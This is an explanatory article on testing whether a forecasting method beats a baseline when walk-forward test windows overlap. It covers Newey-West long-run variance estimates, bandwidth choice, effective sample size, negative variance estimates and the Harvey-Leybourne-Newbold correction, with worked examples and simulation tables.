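# Testing whether one forecasting method beats a baseline when test windows overlap: Newey-West standard errors, bandwidth, one-sided tests and win counts

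## Comparing two forecasting methods over a series of test windows

Forecasters usually choose between methods by testing them on past data. To find out whether a new model improves on a simple baseline, such as repeating the last observed value, they use both to forecast the same period and compare the average errors. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2012) gives the example of two sources of US inflation forecasts. A survey of professionals had a mean squared error of 1.80, and the market for inflation-indexed bonds had one of 1.92. But one source would almost always have a lower error in a given sample even if the two were equally accurate in the long run, so the difference alone does not show whether the survey is more accurate or did better by chance. Telling these apart requires a statistical test, which depends on a reliable estimate of how much the difference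 would vary from sample to sample.

### Walk-forward evaluation

The simplest design splits the record once, trains both methods on the data before some date (the forecast origin), and forecasts what comes after. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) raises two objections to a fixed origin: a single series yields only one forecast for each step ahead, and the errors may reflect some peculiarity of the period tested, such as a Christmas season. Rolling-origin evaluation, also called walk-forward evaluation, repeats the test from successive origins. The forecaster trains both methods on data up to the origin, forecasts the next L periods (the test window), records the losses, then moves the origin forward by S periods and repeats until the data run out. This produces n test windows, each with one loss for the model and one for the baseline.

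The training window can either expand, starting at the beginning of the record and getting longer with each step, or keep a fixed length, dropping its oldest data as it takes in new. According to *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasting, most practitioners prefer expanding windows, especially when the series are short. *Greykite* (2022), which describes LinkedIn's forecasting library, recommends whichever better mimics how the model will run in deployment, and a test period as long as the horizon the forecaster cares about. This advice is sensible, but following it can make test windows overlap, because the application fixes L while the wish for many windows favors a smaller S.

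Singh, Ogunfunmi and Das (2026) used both kinds of training window in *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics*. They trained models of US Treasury yields on 1,044 business days, scored them on the next 15, and then moved everything forward by 5 days. Successive test windows therefore share 10 of their 15 days, and the overlap ratio q = L/S is 15/5 = 3. For the one-year yield, the average root-mean-squared error was 0.1358 for the naive forecast and 0.1352 for an expanding-window ARIMA model, a standard statistical model of time series. Whether this difference of 0.0006 is a real advantage depends on how much information the overlapping windows hold.

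Overlap between test windows is different from overlap between training windows. In the fixed-length version of the Treasury study, successive training windows share 1,039 of 1,044 days. If the origin had moved by 15 days instead of 5, the training windows would still share 1,029 days, but the test windows would share none. Shared training data make successive versions of a model similar, while shared test data put the same outcomes into successive losses, so that one surprising week in the bond market counts in several windows. The ratio q measures only the overlap of test windows, which is what "overlap" means from here on unless qualified.

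### The loss difference and the hypothesis

A loss is a number that grows as a forecast gets worse, such as the mean squared error over the L periods of a window. The choice is the forecaster's. Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, argue that it should come from the decision the forecast serves, which for a trader might mean profit. For window i, the loss difference is

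$$d_i = \text{baseline's loss}_i - \text{model's loss}_i ,$$

so a positive value favours the model. The average over the n windows is $\bar d$. Not everyone subtracts in this order. In *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series* (2026), for example, a negative statistic means that the first-named method did better, and a reader of published results should check the sign before anything else.

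The null hypothesis is that the expected loss difference is zero, $E(d) = 0$, so neither method would have the lower average loss over many repetitions. The p-value is the probability of an average loss difference at least as far from zero as the one observed, if the null hypothesis is true. Forecasters conventionally reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 5%. This test is two-sided, so a large difference in either direction counts as evidence against the null hypothesis.

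A test's size is how often it rejects a true null hypothesis. Size should equal the chosen 5%, but a test that understates the variability of $\bar d$ will have a larger size and will too often indicate that one method is better when it isn't. Power is how often the test rejects a false null hypothesis. Low power makes a failure to reject hard to interpret. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compared neural-network forecasts of the S&P 500 with a naive forecast over 966 trading days and found no significant difference. The paper attributes this result to a test set with too little power, and rightly does not conclude that the methods are equally accurate.

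### From the t-statistic to the long-run variance

The textbook test of a zero mean is the t-statistic,

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{n}} ,$$

where s is the sample standard deviation of the loss differences. The denominator is the standard error, an estimate of how much $\bar d$ would vary from sample to sample, and its formula assumes that the differences are independent of each other. To see what happens otherwise, write $\gamma_j$ for the autocovariance at lag j, the covariance between the loss differences of two windows that lie j steps apart; $\gamma_0$ is the ordinary variance. Adding up the covariances of all pairs of windows gives

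$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{j}{n}\right)\gamma_j\right].$$

If every autocovariance beyond lag 0 is zero, only $\gamma_0/n$ remains, which is what the t-statistic estimates. If they are positive, the t-statistic leaves out part of the variance and comes out too large. As n grows, the expression in square brackets approaches the long-run variance,

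$$V = \gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\gamma_j ,$$

and $V/n$ approximates the variance of the average difference.

Diebold and Lopez point out that the correction can be large even when the correlation is weak, because small correlations add up across lags. Suppose the correlation between windows is 0.1 at each of the first five lags and zero after that. Then V is $1 + 2 \times 0.5 = 2$ times the ordinary variance, the standard error rises by 41%, and a t-statistic of 2.5 falls to about 1.8, below the usual threshold. Autocorrelation is usually positive, at least in macroeconomic forecasting, according to *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026).

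### The Newey-West estimate

The forecaster does not know the autocovariances and has to estimate them from the same n differences:

$$\hat\gamma_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=j+1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)(d_{i-j}-\bar d).$$

Including every sample autocovariance $\hat\gamma_j$ in the formula for V always gives an estimate of zero. This is because the deviations from $\bar d$ sum to zero, and $\hat\gamma_0$ plus twice the sum of every other $\hat\gamma_j$ equals the square of the sum of the deviations, divided by n. The estimate therefore has to stop at some last lag K or give distant lags less weight.

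*Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (Diebold and Mariano, 1995) originally recommended stopping at K and weighting all the included lags equally, with K set one below the forecast horizon. *ForeComp* (2026), the documentation of an R package for such tests, notes that the resulting variance estimate can be negative. For example, if four differences deviate from their average by 1, −1, 1 and −1, then $\hat\gamma_0 = 1$ and $\hat\gamma_1 = -0.75$, and with K = 1 the estimate is $1 + 2(-0.75) = -0.5$. The test's denominator requires the square root of this estimate, so the test cannot be computed when the estimate is negative.

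The usual remedy comes from Newey and West (1986), in *A Simple, Positive Semi-Definite, Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Consistent Covariance Matrix*, which *Econometrica* published in 1987. Their estimate of the long-run variance is

$$\hat V = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(1-\frac{j}{K+1}\right)\hat\gamma_j .$$

The first term is the ordinary variance. The sum adds the covariance between windows up to K steps apart, and the factor 2 appears because each pair of windows enters the variance of an average twice. The expression in brackets is the Bartlett weight, which falls linearly with the lag. With K = 3, the weights on lags 1, 2 and 3 are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. In the example with four differences, lag 1 gets a weight of 0.5 and the estimate becomes $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$.

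The result is positive here because the Bartlett weights make $\hat V$ a scaled sum of squares. Suppose a frame of M = K + 1 consecutive places slides one place at a time along the series of deviations, with zeros added before and after the series, from the first position that touches the data to the last. At each position, the deviations inside the frame are summed and the sum is squared. Two deviations j places apart appear together in exactly M − j positions, so adding up the squares and dividing by nM gives their product the Bartlett weight, 1 − j/M, and reproduces $\hat V$ exactly. $\hat V$ therefore cannot be negative, and it is zero only if all the loss differences are equal. The equal-weight formula cannot be written as a sum of squares in this way.

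The Newey-West estimator is a heteroskedasticity and autocorrelation consistent (HAC) estimator. Heteroskedasticity is variance that changes from one observation to the next. "Consistent" means that the estimate approaches the true long-run variance as n grows, provided K also grows, but more slowly than n. But in a small sample, the declining weights remove part of any real positive autocovariance, and a K that is too small leaves out autocovariances at longer lags.

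### The Diebold-Mariano statistic

Dividing the average difference by the corrected standard error gives the Diebold-Mariano statistic, here with the Newey-West estimate in the denominator:

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat V/n}} .$$

The numerator is the model's average advantage in units of loss, and the denominator is how much that average would typically vary by chance. If the null hypothesis is true and n is large, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects the null when DM is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Fixed-smoothing critical values, which are usually larger, allow for the noise in $\hat V$. With K = 0, DM is the ordinary t-statistic, except that the variance uses a divisor of n instead of n − 1. Diebold calls the test "almost embarrassingly" simple. He says *Econometrica* curtly rejected the paper, with a short report in which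 the reviewer wondered why anyone would care about the subject.

Any regression program that reports Newey-West standard errors can compute the test. In a regression of d on a constant alone, the least-squares coefficient is $\bar d$, the residuals are the deviations $d_i - \bar d$, and the Newey-West standard error of the coefficient is $\sqrt{\hat V/n}$. The t-statistic for the constant is therefore DM, up to a small-sample factor. Stata's *newey* multiplies the variance by n/(n − 1), which raises the standard error by 0.8% for 60 windows. Diebold adds that a forecaster can include other variables in the regression, such as an indicator for recessions, to test whether one method's advantage depends on the state of the economy.

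The word "bandwidth" can mislead because some programs take K, the last lag included, and others take M = K + 1, the first lag with zero weight. Stata takes K. MATLAB's *hac* takes M, and its worked example, with 62 observations, computes a maximum lag of 3 and passes a bandwidth of 4. Both conventions can appear in one program. In *Long-run variance and KPSS testing*, an EViews user, Kristian, had to enter 1 in one command and 2 in another to get the same variance, and a developer explained that the older command takes the number of lags and the newer one takes the bandwidth. Published formulas also differ. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, sum up to lag M but give that lag zero weight, so the last lag that counts is M − 1. Confusing K with M matters most when K is small. If someone wants one lag and enters 1 where the program takes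 M, that lag gets zero weight and the program makes no correction, without any warning.

### What the test assumes

The assumptions apply only to the loss-difference series d. The first is covariance stationarity, which means that the expected loss difference is the same in every window, the variance is finite and positive, and the covariance between two windows depends only on how far apart they are. Diebold accepts that no economic series meets this exactly but defends it as an approximation, partly because problems common to both methods cancel in the subtraction. If both losses drift upward because the world has become harder to predict, their difference may still be stable. An expanding training window makes the assumption less plausible, since a model that learns from more and more data may keep improving relative to its baseline, though Diebold expects the effect to be small in many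 cases. He recommends plotting d and checking it for trends and breaks.

The second assumption is weak dependence, which means that the autocovariances must die out fast enough for their sum to be finite and for the average to be approximately normal. Coroneo and Iacone found that as dependence grows, the test loses power, and past a certain point it rejects true null hypotheses too often. People use the test mostly against baselines, and comparisons with a naive baseline are especially vulnerable because a crude forecast can be wrong in the same direction for a long time. In their application, a simple autoregressive model forecast euro-area inflation better at short horizons than a constant 2%, yet the test did not reject equal accuracy. It can thus be harder to show superiority over a poor baseline than over a good one.

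The test makes no assumption about how the forecasts were produced. It uses only two series of losses, so the forecasts can come from a proprietary system, a survey or a betting market as well as from a model with public equations. Kenneth West, in work that Diebold and Lopez describe, instead assumed that the forecasts came from an estimated regression and corrected explicitly for the error in its parameters. The two statistics can differ when the estimation sample is small, but they agree once it is long relative to the test period. Diebold later objected to the widespread use of his test to compare models rather than forecasts, an objection that depends on which hypothesis the forecaster means to test.

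## How overlap between windows reduces the evidence they carry

Overlapping windows share outcomes, so their loss differences are correlated even when the underlying observations are independent (*Overlapping window tests for correlation and trend*, 2026). For averages, the size of the effect can be calculated by counting the shared periods.

### Correlation between overlapping windows

Let $x_t$ be the baseline's loss minus the model's loss in period t. Suppose that the $x_t$ are independent with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and that $x_t$ is the same in every window that includes period t, whatever the forecast origin. The second assumption holds if each method makes only one forecast for each period, for example when both methods forecast one day ahead and the windows only group the daily losses. A window's loss difference is then the mean of L values of $x_t$, and its variance is $\gamma_0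 = \sigma^2/L$.

Two windows that lie j steps apart start jS periods apart, so they share L − jS periods, as long as jS is less than L. A shared period enters both means with weight 1/L and adds $\sigma^2/L^2$ to their covariance. A period that lies in only one of the windows adds nothing. The autocovariance and the correlation at lag j are therefore

$$\gamma_j = (L-jS)\frac{\sigma^2}{L^2}, \qquad \rho_j = \frac{\gamma_j}{\gamma_0} = 1-\frac{jS}{L} = 1-\frac{j}{q} \quad \text{for } j<q,$$

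and both are zero for larger j. With q = 4, the correlations at lags 1, 2 and 3 are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and windows four or more steps apart are uncorrelated.

Lee (2025), in *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting*, derives the same triangular pattern for rolling averages of monthly investment returns. Averages over 36 months that start one month apart have a correlation of 35/36, or about 0.97, even if past returns do not help predict the next one. Lee warns against mistaking this persistence for predictability. Similarly, in a forecast comparison, a model may beat the baseline in a run of overlapping windows because of a single lucky day.

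The formula is exact only when each window's loss is an average. The Treasury yield study described earlier recorded each window's root-mean-squared error, which is the square root of an average, so the formula only approximates the correlations between its windows. If the periods are independent, windows with no period in common still have a correlation of exactly zero.

### The effective number of windows

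Putting these correlations into the long-run variance gives

$$V = \gamma_0\left[1+2\sum_{1\le j<q}\left(1-\frac{j}{q}\right)\right].$$

If q is a whole number, the sum has q − 1 terms and equals (q − 1)/2, so the bracket reduces to q and $V = q\gamma_0$. For q = 4, the bracket is 1 + 2(0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 4. The true standard error is then twice the one used in the ordinary t-statistic, so an apparent t of 3 is really about 1.5.

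If q is not a whole number, the factor is slightly larger than q. Windows of 5 periods that start 2 periods apart have q = 2.5 and correlations of 0.6 and 0.2, so the factor is 2.6. The factor exceeds q because some periods fall in three windows and others in two, and this uneven weighting makes the average a little less precise.

Since the variance of $\bar d$ is about $q\gamma_0/n$, n overlapping windows are worth about n/q independent ones. Zięba (2010), in *Effective Number of Observations and Unbiased Estimators of Variance for Autocorrelated Data*, defines the effective number of observations as the number of independent observations whose average would have the same variance:

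$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+2\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{j}{n}\right)\rho_j}.$$

For a moving average of m independent values, Zięba shows that the effective number of observations is approximately n/m. Zięba finds the variance formula behind this quantity in a 1935 paper, and lists about a dozen names that later authors, many of them meteorologists, gave to much the same quantity.

For example, with 40 windows and q = 4, the formula gives an effective number of 10.3. The 40 windows cover as much data as 10.75 windows laid end to end, so the overlap has added no evidence. A smaller step does not add evidence either, because the effective number is about n/q = nS/L, and nS is roughly the length of the test record, which is the same for any step. Zięba makes the same point about measurements in general. If a signal has a correlation time of 239 milliseconds and an instrument records it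 for 286 seconds, the readings carry no more information than about 600 independent ones, even if the instrument takes millions.

The effective number is slightly below 10.75 because the windows do not give every period the same weight. Britten-Jones, Neuberger and Nolte (2011), in *Improved Inference in Regression with Overlapping Observations*, show that a regression on overlapping multi-period returns has the same coefficients as a regression on one-period returns with suitably transformed explanatory variables. In a regression on a constant alone, $\bar d$ is therefore a weighted average of the $x_t$, with each period weighted in proportion to the number of windows that contain it. Periods near the ends of the record lie in fewer windows, so they count for less. Under the assumptions made here, the plain average of all the $x_t$ is slightly more precise, so it would be better not to form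 windows.

*New Methods for Inference in Long-Run Predictive Regressions* derives the same correction for regressions on overlapping long-horizon returns by dividing the ordinary t-statistic by the square root of the forecast horizon. With a new window every period, S = 1 and q equals the horizon, so the divisor is √q. This shortcut avoids estimating autocovariances, but in a forecast comparison its accuracy depends on the assumptions about $x_t$. It corrects too much if the overlapping windows contain some new information and too little if dependence continues beyond the overlap.

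Overlap causes a second, smaller error in the ordinary t-statistic. Zięba points out that the sample variance $s^2$ is too small on average when observations are positively correlated, because the sample mean moves with them and their deviations from it shrink. For 40 windows with q = 4, $s^2$ averages about 7% below the true variance of a loss difference. Both errors make the t-statistic too large.

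### The minimum lag range

Windows share periods only at lags below q, and the largest whole number below q is

$$K_0 = \left\lceil \frac{L}{S} \right\rceil - 1,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With q = 4, $K_0$ is 3, which corresponds to a bandwidth M of 4. In the Treasury study, where q = 3, $K_0$ is 2. With q = 2.5 it is also 2. A correction that stops before $K_0$ is certain to leave out correlation that the overlap creates. But $K_0$ is only a minimum, because dependence may continue beyond the overlap, and because the declining Bartlett weights recover only part of the factor q when K is set to $K_0$.

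The most common case in economics is a single forecast h periods ahead, issued every period. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, explain that Diebold and Mariano stop at lag h − 1 because the errors of optimal h-step forecasts are dependent over at most h − 1 lags. For example, a three-day-ahead forecast issued on Monday misses the unforeseeable events of Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. The forecast issued on Tuesday misses those of Wednesday, Thursday and Friday, so it shares two of these days with Monday's forecast. Wednesday's forecast shares one day with Monday's, and Thursday's shares none. The dependence therefore covers lags 1 and 2, and $K_0$ = h − 1 = 2.

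Each of these forecasts has only one target day, so the scored days do not overlap, but the h-period stretches from origin to target do. L in the formula for $K_0$ must therefore be measured from the origin, which gives $K_0$ = h − 1 when S = 1. The same applies whenever scoring starts some time after the origin. If a retailer needs two weeks' notice and scores its forecasts over the following four weeks, surprises from all six weeks affect each window, so with weekly origins $K_0$ is 5, not 3.

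The cutoff still applies in this case, but the triangular pattern of correlations may not. If the series is a random walk, the error of an optimal h-step forecast is the sum of h surprises, and errors j steps apart have a correlation of 1 − j/h. When the surprises are normally distributed, the squared errors have a correlation of (1 − j/h)². For h = 4, these correlations are about 0.56, 0.25 and 0.06, and they multiply the variance of the average squared error by 2.75 instead of 4. So assuming a factor of q can overstate the variance even when the lag range is right.

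### When overlap adds information

In ordinary walk-forward evaluation, the assumption that $x_t$ does not depend on the origin usually fails, because both methods issue new forecasts at each origin. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ma, Pomazkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather service that forecasts the chance of rain for each of the next seven days. By next Sunday, the service has issued seven forecasts for that day. Each revision uses new observations and has a horizon one day shorter, and according to *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026), the shorter horizon generally makes the forecast better on average. Two windows that share this Sunday therefore score different predictions of it, and a model could easily beat the baseline six days ahead but lose to it one day ahead.

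A simple extension of the derivation shows how much this can matter. Split each per-period difference into a part common to every window that contains the period and a part specific to one window. Let r be the common part's share of the variance, and suppose that the specific parts are independent of each other. Only the common part produces correlation between windows, so for a whole-number q

$$\rho_j = r\left(1-\frac{j}{q}\right), \qquad V = \gamma_0\left[1+r(q-1)\right], \qquad n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{1+r(q-1)}.$$

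With q = 4 and r = 1, 100 overlapping windows carry as much evidence as 25 separate ones, as before. With r = 0.5 they carry as much as 40, which is 1.6 times the 25 separate windows that fit in the same record. They would carry as much as 100 only if r were zero, meaning that the shared periods had no common effect on the loss differences.

The size of r depends on how much the forecasts change between origins. Ma and colleagues call this vertical stability and measure it by the variance of successive forecasts for the same target. If neither method revises its forecasts much, the overlapping windows contain nearly the same predictions for the same outcomes, and r is close to 1. Even when the revisions are large, a new forecast tends to resemble the one before it, so the specific parts are probably correlated between neighbouring windows, which would make the real gain smaller than the formula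 gives.

Overlap can also make the comparison fairer. In a daily series with seven-day windows that start seven days apart, every Sunday is forecast at the same horizon. If the model does badly on Sundays, we cannot tell whether the weekday or the horizon is the cause. Starting a window every day tests the model on each weekday at all seven horizons. This is a good reason to use overlapping windows, even if the number of independent windows hardly rises.

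### An audit of overlapping test windows

Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026), in *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, measured the error caused by treating overlapping windows as independent. They audited programs that divide a recording from a wearable sensor into windows and label each one with an activity, such as sitting or climbing stairs. This is classification rather than forecasting, but the statistical problem is nearly the same. To compare two classifiers, they subtracted one's result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) from the other's for each window and tested whether the average difference was zero.

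They first simulated pairs of classifiers that were both correct 80% of the time, so that every rejection at the 5% level was a false positive. They compared a test that assumes independence with one that uses the Bartlett weights of the Newey-West estimator:

| Overlap | q | False positives, assuming independence | False positives, Bartlett correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 5.4% | 5.9% |
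| 50% | 2 | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| 75% | 4 | 16.9% | 7.2% |

The correction removed most of the excess at 75% overlap, but not all, even though Shi and colleagues set the last lag to at least twice $K_0$. They could not show that they had chosen this rule independently of the simulations, so they held it fixed and reran them with new random numbers. The corrected test then rejected 5.5%, 6.4% and 7.9% of the time, slightly worse than in the first run at the two higher overlaps.

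The uncorrected test rejected a true null hypothesis 16.9% of the time, less often than the triangular correlations imply. If 75% overlap had multiplied the variance by 4, the rate would have been about 33%. The observed rate corresponds to a variance about 2 times as large. One likely reason is that each window receives a single label that is either right or wrong, and even when two windows share most of their data, one label can be right and the other wrong.

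The real recordings gave similar results. Shi and colleagues compared two classifiers on two public datasets, one with 51 people and the other with 22. They measured the growth in information by dividing the variance of the average difference without overlap by its variance at 75% overlap. The number of windows grew by a factor of 3.93 to 3.97, but the information grew by a factor of only 1.75 to 1.94. At 75% overlap, the corrected confidence intervals were 1.22 to 1.66 times as wide as those that assumed independence. These results are a reason not to ignore the overlap, but also a reason not to divide the number of windows by four as a fixed rule, which Shi and colleagues explicitly reject. The figures come from only two datasets and two kinds of classifier, so forecasters should not use them as correction factors.

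Correcting for dependence over time is not enough if the claim is about new people and the analysis treats each window as a unit. In a simulation where people differed from each other, the test that assumed independence gave 72.4% false positives, and the Bartlett correction only reduced this to 66.2%. Averaging the differences within each person and testing those averages reduced the rate to 5.5%. More windows from the same people make the estimates for those people more precise, but they do not show how much the next person will differ. In the dataset with 22 people, the estimated difference in accuracy was 0.07 percentage points both for the recordings already made and for new people. The 95% interval was −0.36 to 0.50 for the existing recordings and −4.55 to 4.69 for new people, more than ten times as wide.

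Forecasters face the same problem when they test on many series. A retailer that compares two methods on 20 stores to learn which will do better in new stores has a sample of 20, however many windows it draws from each store. Shi and colleagues note that a test on a single series can support only a claim about that series over time, unless the forecaster adds assumptions about how it relates to others.

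## Setting the bandwidth from the overlap

The most common choice is K = $K_0$, which includes exactly the lags at which windows overlap. The forecaster then uses ordinary critical values, either from the normal distribution or from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has slightly thicker tails. The main argument for this choice is that L and S determine $K_0$ before the forecaster computes any losses. The forecaster doesn't have to use a short, noisy series to estimate how many lags the dependence spans, and can't try several bandwidths and report the one with the smallest p-value. If overlap is the only source of dependence, stopping at $K_0$ also leaves out lags whose sample autocovariances would add only noise.

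### The h − 1 rule

The rule goes back to tests of currency markets. Hansen and Hodrick (1980), in *Forward Exchange-Rates as Optimal Predictors of Future Spot Rates*, studied whether the forward rate, a price agreed now for currency delivered later, is the best available forecast of the market rate on the delivery date. When observations are closer together than the length of the contract, the forecast errors overlap. *Expectations and the Forward Exchange Rate* warns that ordinary least squares inference is incorrect in this situation, and gives the example of weekly data and one-month contracts. If a month is four weeks, each contract shares at least one week with each of the next three, so $K_0$ = 3. Hansen-Hodrick standard errors allow for the overlap by adding the autocovariances up to the last overlapping lag, all at full weight.

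Diebold and Mariano used the same cutoff, lag h − 1, to compare forecasts. The cutoff holds for optimal forecasts because, when a forecaster issues an h-step forecast, the errors of all forecasts issued h or more steps earlier are already known. If those errors helped to predict the new forecast's error, the forecaster could use them to improve the forecast, so it would not be optimal.

Krüger and Plett (2024), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, derive a similar result for irregular schedules. They study forecasts of a calendar year's economic growth, which institutions revise as the year goes on. In their model, weekly growth is autocorrelated, but the errors of two optimal forecasts are independent if the periods from forecast date to target date do not overlap. This no longer holds if forecasters see the weekly data with measurement error, because later data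 can then correct their estimates for several past periods at once.

Real forecasts are not optimal, and a naive baseline is not designed to be. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) accept that the dependence may last longer than h − 1 lags in practice, but still consider the cutoff "reasonable and practically useful".

Krüger and Plett's tests show why a fixed rule is attractive. They compared their prediction intervals with those from a survey of US forecasters, using one observation per year, which left 36 to 42 loss differences at each horizon. With R's *NeweyWest* function, which by default chooses the bandwidth from the data, their intervals were significantly better for GDP at the three shortest horizons. But some other treatments of autocorrelation gave considerably higher p-values at the four shortest horizons. All four are shorter than a year,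 so successive forecasts do not overlap, and the h − 1 rule would have removed the choice of bandwidth by setting K to 0.

### Equal weights and negative variances

If the correlation ends at $K_0$, the obvious estimate of the long-run variance gives every included lag its full weight:

$$\hat V_{eq} = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{K_0}\hat\gamma_j .$$

Econometricians call this the rectangular or truncated estimator because its weights are 1 up to $K_0$ and 0 beyond it. Its expected value is correct apart from a small-sample bias. For q = 4 and the triangular correlations derived earlier, the correct value is 4 times the ordinary variance.

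Its disadvantage is that it can be negative. Diebold and Mariano expected this to be rare, and a later simulation study by Todd Clark found it in fewer than 3% of samples, but both looked only at forecasts one or two steps ahead. Harvey and colleagues simulated horizons of up to six steps, with 10,000 samples for each combination of horizon and sample size. The table gives the share of negative estimates when two methods are equally accurate and their errors have no serial correlation:

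| Horizon h | Lags included | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 32 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 7.4% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 3 | 27.5% | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 5 | 42.2% | 21.7% | 8.5% | 1.7% |

Strong serial correlation, the more relevant case for overlapping windows, makes negative estimates less common. At h = 6, the shares of negative estimates are then 36.7%, 12.1%, 2.4% and 0.1%.

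The rates are high in the smallest samples because, as noted earlier, $\hat\gamma_0$ plus twice the sum of all the other sample autocovariances is always zero. With eight forecasts there are only seven lags. An estimate that includes the first five equals $-2(\hat\gamma_6+\hat\gamma_7)$, so it is negative whenever $\hat\gamma_6+\hat\gamma_7$ is positive. With 64 forecasts, the estimate omits 58 lags, and this constraint matters much less.

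Samples this small are common in economics. Harvey and colleagues repeated the exercise with settings from a published study of euro-area inflation. About 15% of the estimates were negative with 25 quarterly forecasts two years ahead, and about a third with 21 forecasts three years ahead.

Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite and automatically rejects the null hypothesis in a two-sided test. With eight forecasts six steps ahead, negative estimates alone would then produce false positives in 42% of samples. Harvey and colleagues also considered replacing the estimate with $\hat\gamma_0$, switching to Bartlett weights, and not rejecting. Not rejecting is the safest of these, although it reduces power. It is also easy to justify, because a negative estimate means the series is too short to estimate so many autocovariances.

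The original regression version also has problems at long horizons. In *Dividend Yields and Expected Stock Returns*, Hodrick found in simulations that the procedure he had developed with Hansen was biased at these horizons and that several alternatives did better.

### The Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold correction

Even when the equal-weight estimate is positive, it is too small on average because, like the sample variance, it uses deviations from $\bar d$ instead of the unknown true mean. The expected value of each sample autocovariance is approximately

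$$E(\hat\gamma_j) \approx \left(1-\frac{j}{n}\right)\left[\gamma_j-\operatorname{Var}(\bar d)\right].$$

Adding these up with equal weights for lags 1 to h − 1, and dividing by n, gives

$$E\left(\frac{\hat V_{eq}}{n}\right) \approx \operatorname{Var}(\bar d)\,\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}.$$

Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed in 1997 to multiply the Diebold-Mariano statistic by the square root of this last fraction:

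$$DM^{*} = DM\,\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}} .$$

They also replaced the normal critical values with those of the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For overlapping windows, h is $K_0$ + 1. With 60 windows and q = 4, the factor is 0.94, so a statistic of 2.10 falls to 1.98. The critical value rises from 1.96 to 2.00, and the result is no longer significant at the 5% level. With 16 forecasts six steps ahead, the factor is only 0.66. If h = 1, the corrected test is exactly the textbook t-test.

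The correction works because each true autocovariance has the same weight, 1 − j/n, in the expected estimate as in the variance of $\bar d$. The expected estimate is therefore a known fraction of the variance, whatever the autocovariances are. Bartlett weights shrink distant lags more than near ones, so the fraction depends on the unknown autocovariances. Harvey and colleagues note that an equivalent correction for the Bartlett estimate would in effect turn it back into the equal-weight estimate.

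Users still try to combine the two. In *DMARIANO*, a thread on the forum of the econometrics program RATS, a user wanted to apply the correction with Newey-West weights and 15 lags to annual forecasts updated every month. Tom Doan replied that the modification is "strictly for the truncated kernel", meaning equal weights. The combination does not deal with the larger bias that Bartlett weights introduce, although it may look cautious because the factor always makes the statistic smaller.

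### Why Bartlett weights need more lags

The Newey-West estimate cannot be negative, so many forecasters use it with the same $K_0$ lags. But the cutoff comes from an argument for equal weights, and Bartlett weights remove part of the correlation that the overlap creates. For a whole-number q, triangular correlations and K of at least $K_0$, the expected estimate in a long series is

$$\frac{E(\hat V)}{\gamma_0} \approx 1+2\sum_{j=1}^{q-1}\left(1-\frac{j}{q}\right)\left(1-\frac{j}{K+1}\right) = q-\frac{q^2-1}{3(K+1)} .$$

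The correct value is q, and the last term is the shortfall. With K = $K_0$, the Bartlett weights are equal to the correlations, so the formula in effect squares each correlation. For q = 4 this gives 1 + 2(0.5625 + 0.25 + 0.0625) = 2.75 instead of 4. The t-statistic is then √(4/2.75) = 1.21 times as large as it should be, and a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects a true null hypothesis about 10% of the time.

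The table extends the calculation to other lag counts and to q = 12, where each window shares data with the next 11:

| q | K | Expected estimate, in units of $\gamma_0$ | t too large by | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2.75 | 21% | 10% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.29 | 10% | 7.6% |
| 4 | 15 | 3.69 | 4% | 6.0% |
| 12 | 3 | 3.58 | 83% | 28% |
| 12 | 11 | 8.03 | 22% | 11% |
| 12 | 22 | 9.93 | 10% | 7.5% |

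These rates reflect only the shortfall. In a short series, the bias from using $\bar d$ and the noise in the estimate raise them further. In simulations by Harvey and colleagues, the test also rejects too often with Bartlett weights and h − 1 lags.

More data does not remove the shortfall, because n does not appear in the formula. The Newey-West estimator is consistent only if K grows with n, but tying K to the overlap holds it fixed. For large q and K = $K_0$, the estimate approaches two thirds of the true variance.

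The Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold factor does not replace extra lags. In the example with 60 windows and q = 4, it reduces the statistic by 6%, whereas correcting the Bartlett shortfall alone requires a reduction of 17%. In a long series the factor approaches 1, so it makes almost no correction.

If the overlapping windows contain partly new information, the triangular pattern overstates their correlation, and the shortfall is smaller but still present. For example, if only half of the variance of each period's loss difference is common to the windows that contain it, r = 0.5 in the earlier notation. With q = 4 and K = 3, the expected estimate is 1.88 when the true value is 2.5, so the t-statistic is 15% too large and the false-positive rate is 9%.

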